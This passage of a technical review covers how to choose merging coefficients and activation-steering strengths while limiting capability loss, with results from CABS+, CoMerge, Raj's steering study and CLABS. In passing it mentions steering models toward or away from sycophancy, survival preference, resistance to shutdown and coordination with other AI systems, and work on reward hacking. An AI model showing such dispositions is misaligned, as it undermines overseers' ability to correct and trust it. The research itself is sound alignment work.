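The search needs examples of each task to calculate a loss, which it compares with the task's loss when every coefficient is 1. A rise counts 100 times as much as a fall of the same percentage, so that the search doesn't improve one task at the expense of another. If one task's loss falls by 20% and another's rises by 1%, the total penalty is −0.20 + 1.00 = 0.80, which is worse than the penalty of 0 for leaving every coefficient at 1.

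Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on four text classification tasks with RoBERTa and on a merge of two versions of Mistral-7B:

| Merge | Method | Average score | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, four tasks | AdaMerging | 80.5% | 12 minutes | 6.7 GB |
| RoBERTa, four tasks | CABS+ | 82.4% | 3 minutes | 3.8 GB |
| Mistral-7B, two models | AdaMerging | 75.9% | 1 hour | 66.7 GB |
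| Mistral-7B, two models | CABS+ | 76.7% | 1 hour | 16.0 GB |

On Mistral, CABS+ used less than a quarter of the memory. The gain in accuracy was small. WUDI-Merging, a competing method, scored slightly higher (76.8%) with 12 GB of memory but took four hours.

The best evidence that the coefficient search itself helps comes from a merge of two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. With the same pruning, replacing a grid search with CMA-ES and the new penalty raised the average over six tests from 42.2% to 45.1%. About three-quarters of that gain came from IFEval, which rose from 44.5% to 57.3%. One of the two source models already scored 55.9% on IFEval, so the grid search had probably given that model too little weight.

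*CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) again uses gradients to choose coefficients, but trains them on whole answers. It merges five versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each specialized in one area (safety, instruction following, mathematics, coding or multilingual questions). Each of 289 parts of the network gets its own coefficient for each version, 1,445 in all. CoMerge trains these coefficients with DPO on 1,000 prompts from each specialist's training set, using the specialist's answer as the preferred one and the answer of a simple merge at λ = 0.4 as the rejected one.

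This assumes that the specialist's answer is better, but that is often doubtful. In a test with the smaller Gemma 2 2B, another language model rated the rejected answer higher in 1,086 of 5,000 pairs. But swapping the two answers in those pairs made the merged model slightly worse. Perhaps the contrast between the answers helps fit the coefficients because it reflects what merging has changed, even when the specialist's answer isn't better in general.

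The table gives scores relative to the specialists, where 1 means that the merged model matches them:

| Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Average of five skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.869 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| AdaMerging, adapted to generate text | 0.936 | 1.001 | 0.979 |
| CoMerge, one coefficient per specialist | 0.986 | not given | 0.982 |
| CoMerge, 1,445 coefficients | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
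| DPO on all the weights | 0.933 | 1.016 | 0.998 |

Five well-chosen coefficients account for about two-thirds of CoMerge's gain over task arithmetic, although CoMerge also prunes the task vectors, which may explain part of that gain. The rejected answers also helped, since training the 1,445 coefficients on the specialists' answers alone gave a lower average of 0.984. On smaller models, CoMerge had little or no advantage over the best competing merge, averaging 0.970 against 0.965 on Llama 3.2 3B and tying at 0.932 on Gemma 2 2B.

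CoMerge reached its best result in 38 minutes on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory, not counting the time to generate the answers. DPO on all the weights took 96 GPU-minutes across four such GPUs. CoMerge takes less compute than retraining a model, but it still needs far more hardware than choosing coefficients with a formula.

### Abilities that the objective leaves out

All of these methods can select coefficients that damage an ability outside the merged tasks, because their objectives don't measure it. Suppose λ = 0.8 gives 90.0% accuracy on the merged tasks and lowers the score on an unrelated reasoning test by 3.2 points. At λ = 1, accuracy on the merged tasks is 90.2%, and the drop on the reasoning test is 5 points by the quadratic rule. The search will select λ = 1, which gains 0.2 points on the merged tasks but loses another 1.8 points on the reasoning test.

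Two safeguards described above don't solve this problem, because each uses a merged model as its reference and can't detect abilities that this model may already have lost. CABS+ penalizes losses relative to the merge with every coefficient at 1, and CoMerge's DPO training discourages large departures from CoMerge's own initial merge.

Tests on unfamiliar tasks give only limited evidence that a merged model has kept all of the original's abilities. Yang and colleagues report that AdaMerging beat task arithmetic and TIES by 4.4 to 9.1% on image tasks left out of the merge, but this only shows an advantage over other merges. On questions about law, finance and medicine, Zhou and colleagues found that all the merges of Llama-2-7B scored within 0.4 points of one another, so the choice of coefficients made little difference there.

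The obvious solution is to include a control task in the search, as Ilharco and colleagues did for negation, but this is rare in work on merging. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) comes close. It combines a task vector from supervised fine-tuning with one from reinforcement learning, and searches 100 pairs of coefficients between 0 and 2 for those that make the model's repeated answers to the same question agree while keeping perplexity low. The method needs no labels, but consistent answers can be wrong, and low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the model can still reason.

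Any of the search methods could add a control task with little extra work. For example, CABS+ could treat GSM8K as one more task, with the unedited model's loss as the baseline. Someone would still have to decide how far the loss may rise above that baseline, just as the user must choose the average strength in Lin and colleagues' layer-wise averaging.

### Training updates to stay small

The methods so far accept a finished task vector and look for the right coefficient. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering*, instead change how the vector is trained. In their experiments, an image classifier learns a series of tasks without access to earlier data. For each task they train a LoRA update, the product of two small matrices B and A, and add it to the model with a coefficient λ. Their method, proximity-regularized merging, minimizes

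training loss + μ(‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖²)

where A₀ and B₀ are the matrices' starting values and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the update short, which by the quadratic rule should reduce the damage to earlier tasks at every λ.

They compared this with P&M, a method that trains updates to tolerate random changes in their own strength and then calculates λ for each task from an estimate of curvature. On ten tasks made from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other artistic images, average accuracy over the course of training was:

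| Training | λ = 0.8 for every task | λ calculated for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 82.3% | 85.6% |
| With the penalty | 86.4% | 86.0% |

Calculating λ instead of using a fixed value adds 3.3 points without the penalty but gives no advantage with it. With the penalty, the share of tested coefficients that came within one point of the best accuracy also rose from 44% to 91%.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained two updates for the fifth task from the same starting model, one with the penalty and one without. They then swapped the updates' lengths without changing their directions, and tested each version at values of λ from 0 to 1. The last column below adds the reported gap between λ = 0.8 and the best λ to the accuracy at 0.8:

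| Direction | Length | Range of accuracy over all λ | Accuracy at λ = 0.8 | Accuracy at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 11.72 | 17.8 points | 66.7% | 77.5% |
| Without penalty | 1.56 | 2.4 points | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| With penalty | 1.56 | 3.1 points | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| With penalty | 11.72 | 70.0 points | 14.1% | 77.3% |

Shortening the ordinary update gave almost the same stability as training with the penalty, and lengthening the penalized update destroyed that stability. When Liu and colleagues scaled both updates by factors from 0 to 2, the sensitivity to λ changed gradually with length. They conclude that length explains much of the sensitivity, though direction may still contribute.

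The best accuracy, shown in the last column, is nearly the same in every row, which suggests that the penalty did not make a better result possible in this test. It mainly moved the best result close to λ = 0.8. Shortening a vector from length 11.72 to 1.56 and applying it at 0.8 is the same edit as applying the original at 0.11. The coefficient seems to stop mattering largely because the range from 0 to 1 now covers only the first 13% of the original path.

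The benefit may be larger over a full series of tasks, because damage from one update carries over to the next. When the same experiment started from a CLIP model, the penalty raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 85.6% even with λ calculated for each task. It also improved all seven merging rules that Liu and colleagues tried with that model.

It is harder to judge whether a shorter update loses some of its intended effect. In the swap test, accuracy with the penalized update varied by only 3.1 points over a range of λ that included 0, which removes the update, so the update added at most 3.1 points. Leaving out the penalized updates lowered average accuracy over all ten tasks from 86.4% to 84.5%. Most of the new skill must therefore lie elsewhere, probably in the separate output layer that the researchers train for each task, which makes the wide range of safe coefficients less impressive.

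A behavioral edit to a language model usually can't rely on a separate output layer, so its effect has to come from the update. If behavior changes in proportion to the update's length, shortening the update to 13% of its length without changing its direction would leave only about 13% of the effect. Training with the penalty could preserve more of the effect by finding a direction that produces more change per unit of length, as DisTaC's retraining did for image classifiers. The penalized direction was certainly more potent. Its estimated interference with earlier tasks was about ten times as high for a given length, which is why it failed so badly when the update was lengthened.

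The penalty can also be too strong. Accuracy peaked at μ between 0.003 and 0.01 and fell at higher values, because the model could no longer learn the new task well. The learning rate may involve a similar trade-off. When *CABS+* varied it before merging, average accuracy was 79.2% at the lowest rate, 81.3% at an intermediate one and 80.7% at the highest. These experiments include no comparable measurements of traits such as tone or refusal, so how much behavioral change the penalty prevents is unknown. To show an advantage, a penalized edit would have to change behavior more than an ordinary edit scaled back to the same capability loss.

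## Choosing steering strength under a limit on capability loss

A rule for choosing the steering strength α needs an objective, a limit on capability loss, and a test on data not used to choose α. Most rules in use lack at least one of these. Raj's study of four models is the fullest test so far of a rule with all three.

### Coherence and cross-entropy thresholds

One approach is to steer as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did this for 36 writing styles, such as rhyme and formal tone, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each style, they tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers. They kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, then tried nearby strengths in steps of 0.1.

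Each setting in the first search was tested on only five questions, so a good score could easily be luck. Even after tuning, some styles barely appeared or made the text incoherent, and many weakened when the models wrote summaries or emails instead of answering short questions. A fluent but wrong answer can also pass a coherence threshold.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead raised each vector's strength until the model's cross-entropy was 0.5 above normal. They needed to compare the effects of 50,000 vectors on Gemma 2 2B, and some vectors disturb the model far more than others at the same α. A rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, which is a large increase for an edit intended for practical use. The rule also doesn't optimize for the target behavior, so it may set a vector's strength well above the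 value where that behavior peaks.

To judge the finished vectors, Chalnev and colleagues multiplied a behavior score by a coherence score and looked for the steering strength α with the highest product. This method sets no explicit limit on coherence loss. A behavior score of 0.9 with a coherence score of 0.4 gives 0.36, the same as 0.6 for both.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, look for the range of α over which a behavior responds. If f(α) is the behavior score, they choose the endpoints A and B that minimize

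½(|f_min − f(A)| + |f_max − f(B)|) + 0.1(1 − (f(B) − f(A))/(B − A))

The first part favors a range that reaches the lowest and highest scores, and the second favors a steep rise between them. They then relabel A as −1 and B as 1, which makes settings for different behaviors easier to compare. For a power-seeking vector in Llama 2 7B Chat, the responsive range ran from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a new setting of 1 corresponds to an original α of about 0.5. Because f measures only the behavior, a setting of 1 can still damage the model.

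Based on their theorems about steering strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest α before the model clearly breaks down, for example by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. They then suggest searching below that value for the α that makes the model express the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen limit. In the six-token example above, cross-entropy rises by about 0.81α², so a limit of 0.2 allows an α of about 0.5. This raises the probability of lower-case letters after a context in capitals from 10% to 42%. A limit of 0.86 would allow α = 1, which raises that probability to 80%.

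### Limits on KL divergence

Other rules limit how far steering moves the model's predictions. In *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers language model agents, the software compares a fixed list of strengths as the model writes. It uses the largest α that satisfies

KL(p₀‖p_α) ≤ k

where p₀ and p_α are the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and k is the limit.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, calculate the largest α directly. Let a be the length of the change in the model's token scores (the numbers that go into the softmax) for each unit of α. Their formula includes a correction for curvature. Where curvature is negligible, it reduces to

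α_max ≈ 2√k / a

With their limit of k = 0.001 and a = 0.5, α could be at most about 0.13. Doubling that maximum strength would require a limit four times as large.

This method made reasoning models write shorter solutions. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning on GSM8K became 67% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 0.2%. This shows that steering need not harm a model's mathematical ability, at least when the vector comes from concise, correct solutions to similar problems.

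The limit is less strict than it looks. Azizi and colleagues estimate the formula's parameter a as the median over 50 activations, so about half of those activations are at least as sensitive as the formula assumes. Small divergences also add up over a long answer, so a divergence of 0.001 per token would total 1 after 1,000 tokens.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why vectors of equal length can need different strengths. When a small vector is added just before the model computes its token scores, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the resulting score changes. This is the variance rule given earlier for cross-entropy, with score changes in place of log-odds. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, raising one score by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.04 and a divergence of about 0.02.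 Raising both by 0.2 gives a divergence of zero, because only differences between scores matter.

Their method, MISVO, chooses the direction and the strength together. It adjusts a separate vector for each position in an answer to maximize

expected reward − w × estimated KL divergence

where w sets the price of changing the model's predictions. Across four models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, it found the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. It needs a reward function and many trial answers for each prompt, however, and someone still has to choose w. The estimate is also accurate only for small vectors.

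The text used to measure KL matters as much as the limit. Azizi and colleagues calibrate on problems like the ones they want to steer, so their limit restricts the intended change along with any side effects. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, measures KL on neutral prompts instead. It adjusts every vector until the divergence on these prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11, without using behavior scores. This comes closer to limiting only side effects, although a small average divergence doesn't guarantee that the model can still solve a long problem.

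### Selecting a strength and then freezing it

Raj sets the budget in terms of test scores. The study covers Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It steers each model toward and away from seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, preference for its own survival, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. That makes 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. The procedure for each model and behavior is:

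1. Build a steering vector at every layer from pairs of contrasting answers.
2. On a separate set of questions, choose the layer where steering in both directions changes the behavior most.
3. At that layer, test α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 on about 1,500 questions each from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense).
4. For each direction, keep the α that changes the behavior most while staying within the capability budget ε.
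5. Freeze the layer and α, then test them on new behavior questions and new capability questions.

If no nonzero α is both useful and within the budget, step 4 selects α = 0. A failure in step 5 never leads to a new choice of α, because repeated attempts would make the final test part of the tuning.

The budget applies to a lower confidence bound instead of the measured change in accuracy. To calculate it, Raj draws 10,000 random resamples of the questions, keeps the steered and unsteered answers to each question together, and looks at how much the change in accuracy varies. If L is this bound for one test, a strength is acceptable when

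L ≥ −ε on all three tests

Requiring the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit on capability loss is a demanding standard. Suppose steering turns 75 of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 75 from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of about 1.6 percentage points. This steering strength therefore meets a 3-point limit but not a 1-point limit. Meeting the 1-point limit with the same rate of changed answers would take about 3,800 questions.

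The results for the three budgets were:

| Capability budget | Settings with nonzero α | Behavior confirmed | Capability confirmed | Both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not given | not given | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero settings, so they understate the difference between the budgets. Of all 56 combinations, 16% gave a confirmed edit with a 1-point budget and 71% with a 3-point budget. Raising the budget from 3 points to 5 added only three more confirmed edits.

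The behavioral gains held up on new questions, averaging 12.4 percentage points across the 109 different nonzero settings, compared with 12.5 on the questions used for selection. It was much harder to confirm that settings stayed within the limit on capability loss, especially when that limit was 1 point. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures may be due to chance. A setting whose lower bound is expected to fall exactly on the limit will fail a fresh test about half the time, and each setting has to pass three tests.

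Results also differed by model. With a limit of 1 point, four of Mistral's five nonzero settings survived and none of Llama 2's three did. With a limit of 3 points, Mistral had the fewest surviving settings (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 had the most (12). MMLU often set the limit for Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often set it for the others. A budget based on only one of these tests would have allowed stronger edits in some models.

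Raj chose the layer before measuring capability. A neighboring layer with a slightly weaker effect might have reduced capability much less, so the best achievable trade-off could be better than the reported one.

### Comparing the vectors with random ones

A behavior score can also change because steering disturbs the model generally. To check for this, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vectors, using 20 of each. Random vectors of the same length test whether the vector's size alone is enough to change the score. Shuffled vectors come from the same examples, but with the positive and negative answers swapped at random in about half the pairs. KL-matched vectors are random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

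| Control | Average gain in the intended behavior | Settings where the real vector clearly beat the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72% |
| Random, same KL divergence | 0.3 points | 84% |

The real vectors gained 12.4 points, so size alone doesn't explain the behavior. The KL-matched control is the most informative because it also rules out general disruption of the model's output as the cause. The shuffled vectors came closest to the real ones in individual cases, probably because some still point partly along the real direction.

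Random vectors aren't always this harmless. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors for critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. They measured the log-odds of the answer that agrees with the user. In Gemma 2 27B, random vectors of the same length lowered the log-odds by only 0.15 on average. In Qwen 3 32B, they lowered it by an average of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors, and the role vectors beat that average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Part of the apparent success in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, so each new model needs its own random-vector controls.

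### Losses outside the protected tests

The GSM8K loss mentioned at the start occurred at the settings Raj chose under a 3-point limit on capability loss, which didn't include GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, but only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop individually, so we can't tell from this result which edits were responsible.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, a cross-entropy increase of about 0.064. The limit of 0.5 that Chalnev and colleagues used is almost eight times as large. Under the quadratic rule, it would allow nearly three times the steering strength, though this comparison is rough because the models differ.

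Relative strength η predicted these losses fairly well. Its rank correlation was 0.82 with the rise in cross-entropy and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K. When two edits change the behavior equally, someone without time for a full set of tests could at least choose the one with the lower η.

The angle between vectors was much less useful. In 1,176 comparisons at η = 0.20, Raj measured whether steering one behavior also changed another. The cosine similarity between the two behaviors' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the size and direction of the unintended change. When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation fell to 0.04, so the angle was almost no help in predicting the size of the side effect. These comparisons didn't test whether angles predict capability loss.

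The intended behavior transferred unevenly to new material. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language research or politics and tested each vector on the other subject. The vectors shifted behavior in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, with clear statistical support in 9. Vectors with a statistically supported effect on their own subject typically kept a little under half of that effect on the other.

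Free text was harder still. GPT-5.6 Sol scored answers to 24 prompts per behavior from 0 to 4:

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering changed as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination appears to have increased it slightly. The same hallucination vectors had worked in seven of eight cases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when the model only had to choose between two answers. So the answer format seems to matter more here than the subject.

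Some edited models also failed to end their answers, a problem that multiple-choice tests cannot detect. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, its answers to 7 of 24 prompts had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Steering the model toward hallucination had the same effect on 5 of 24 prompts.

### Strengths that adapt to the input

A fixed α shifts every token's activation by the same amount, including tokens that already express the behavior. The theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predicts that the best strength varies with the context. Several methods therefore set how far to move an activation based on its position along the steering vector.

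*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares ordinary addition with caps and floors. If v has length 1 and s is an activation's position along v, a cap at c changes the activation to

h − max(0, s − c)v

An activation below the cap stays the same, and one above it moves back to c. A floor does the reverse and raises activations that are too low. Ogasawara and colleagues move every activation to the same chosen position, which they call parameterized steering. The next table shows how three methods would reduce a behavior in three activations:

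| Original position | Add −2 | Cap at 5 | Set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes | 12 | 4 | 21 |

The cap and ordinary addition have the same effect on the most extreme activation. If capability loss grows with the square of the change, the cap causes only a third as much loss as addition. Setting every position to 3 causes the most loss in this example, and it increases the behavior in the first activation. Ogasawara and colleagues found that parameterized steering changed behavior about as well as ordinary steering, so its main advantage is that the setting is easier to interpret.

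A cap still needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold changes more activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) varied the threshold and the range of layers in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared the rate of harmful answers with average scores on four tests, including GSM8K and a harder version of MMLU. Capping along the main direction in which the models' roles vary reduced capability more than capping along the "assistant axis", especially in Qwen, and prevented fewer harmful answers.

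*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces steering strength when an activation already matches the desired behavior or when the prompt looks unlike the examples used to build the vector. The strength reaches zero if the prompt is more unusual than every example in a reference set. This should protect unrelated abilities, provided that the prompts that require them look unusual.

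### Feedback from earlier tokens

An adaptive method can also take account of what the model has already written. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, keep α fixed and adjust how often they apply it. Their method, CLABS, works like a thermostat. Before steering each token, it measures the activation's alignment s_t with the target behavior, in standard deviations from a typical value. It compares this with a target s* and calculates

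e_t = s* − s_t

ē_t = (1 − β)ē_{t−1} + βe_t

q_t = q₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t

Here e_t is the current shortfall and ē_t is a running average of recent ones. The probability of steering the token is q_t, limited to between 0 and 1. The baseline q₀ is its value when there is no shortfall, κ_p and κ_i set how strongly it responds to e_t and ē_t, and β sets how quickly older shortfalls lose weight in the average.

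Suppose q₀ = 0.3, κ_p = 0.1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If a token is 2 standard deviations short after a stretch with no shortfall, the running average is 0.2 and the steering probability is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.54. If the text stays 2 standard deviations short for ten tokens, the running average reaches 1.3 and the probability rises to 0.76, so a lasting shortfall gets more correction than a brief one.

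Feedback can also overcorrect and make the behavior swing back and forth. To find safe settings, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that alignment follows

s_{t+1} = φs_t + (1 − φ)s₀ + g m_t + noise

where φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, s₀ is the level without steering, g is the effect of steering one token, and m_t is 1 for a steered token and 0 otherwise. They prove that the average settles down if

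0 ≤ φ − gκ_p < 1 and 0 ≤ gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκ_p)/β

With φ = 0.8 and g = 0.5, the settings above easily meet both conditions. The shortfall that remains is

e = [(1 − φ)(s* − s₀) − gq₀] / [1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i)]

If the unsteered model is 2 standard deviations below the target, steering a fixed 30% of tokens leaves a shortfall of 1.25. Feedback from the current token reduces it to 1.00, and adding the running average reduces it to 0.71. Part of this improvement comes from steering more often, since the share of tokens steered rises to 51%. Eshraghi and colleagues adjusted q₀ in their experiments so that every method steered about the same share.

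The results for reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, measured on general instructions, were:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity of the answers | Preferred to unsteered answers (GPT-5 mini) | Preferred to unsteered answers (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | | |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Half, the least aligned | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, with CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

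Choosing the right tokens clearly helped, but using a memory of earlier ones made little difference at this rate. CLABS's advantage was largest when it could steer only a few tokens. In separate experiments on expressing fear or sadness, steering about half the tokens with CLABS gave 89 to 92% of the effect of steering them all.

The main comparison omits the simple alternative of steering every token at half strength. By the quadratic rule, this should cause a quarter of the loss from full steering, while steering half the tokens at full strength should cause half. For these answers, a quarter of the loss would mean a perplexity of about 26.6. CLABS still looks better than that, but only a direct test could confirm it. The table also doesn't measure knowledge or multi-step reasoning.

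Feedback doesn't always mean adapting to the input. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply it from layer to layer while building the vectors. If r_k is the average difference between desired and undesired examples at layer k, the vector they add is

K_p r_k + K_i(r_0 + … + r_{k−1}) + K_d(r_k − r_{k−1})

The middle term corrects differences that persist across layers, and the last one limits overshoot. The resulting vectors are the same for every prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the method reduced toxic outputs from 5.8% to 0.7%, while MMLU fell from 65.3% to 64.5% and perplexity rose from 9.06 to 9.56. Without those two terms, the method left 1.2% of outputs toxic, with slightly lower MMLU and higher perplexity, so they seem to have improved the trade-off.

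For robots, feedback can come from the physical world. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces a constant activation with one that depends on how far the robot is from a target, such as twice the starting height. The paper notes that constant settings often make robots worse at their tasks, as Tcheng and Zhu also found.

### What a principled rule needs, and how much applies to weight edits

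Choosing a steering strength without limiting capability loss can produce a broken model. Kelkar and colleagues chose the strength whose effect on sycophancy differed most from that of random vectors, and did not exclude strengths that damaged the text. For a "pacifist" vector in Qwen 3 32B, this rule gave a strength of 500, at which the model repeated one phrase over and over. Because they had set the strengths before the final tests, those tests exposed the problem but couldn't prevent it.

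Retesting the chosen steering strength matters most for capability. In Raj's study, the behavioral gains barely changed on new questions, but many settings that had met the 1-point budget failed to meet it when retested. The final test should also include a task that the budget doesn't cover, preferably one with long answers. If steering changes a fifth of the answers without lowering accuracy, confirming that GSM8K accuracy drops by no more than 3 points takes about 850 problems, far more than the 64 that Raj used.

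No rule can determine how large the budget should be. A 3-point loss may be acceptable in a chatbot that writes in a particular style but not in one that gives medical advice. But stating the budget lets other people see that choice and disagree with it.

Most of this procedure works for weight edits if we replace α with the merging coefficient λ. A researcher can test a range of λ values, keep the strongest edit whose lower confidence bounds stay within the budget, and test it once on new questions. Ilharco and colleagues limited the loss on a control task, and Kasliwal and colleagues limited refusals of harmless requests, but neither limit used a confidence bound like Raj's. With several task vectors there are many more combinations to try, so more will pass by luck and the final test matters more.

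The same controls work for weight edits. Instead of a random steering vector, a researcher can use a random weight change with the same length in each layer as the real edit, or scale it to match the real edit's KL divergence. KL limits apply directly, because they depend only on the model's output. For small edits, KL grows with λ², so the researcher can estimate the strength that reaches the limit from one measurement. If KL is 0.02 at λ = 0.25, it should reach a limit of 0.08 at about λ = 0.5. This estimate can fail at higher strengths, so the researcher still has to measure KL at the new λ.

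Caps and token-by-token feedback don't work with an ordinary merged model because its weights stay the same for every input. A system that keeps the update separate, as LoRA allows, could change λ for each request or even each token. This would require extra computation while the model runs, which merging normally avoids.
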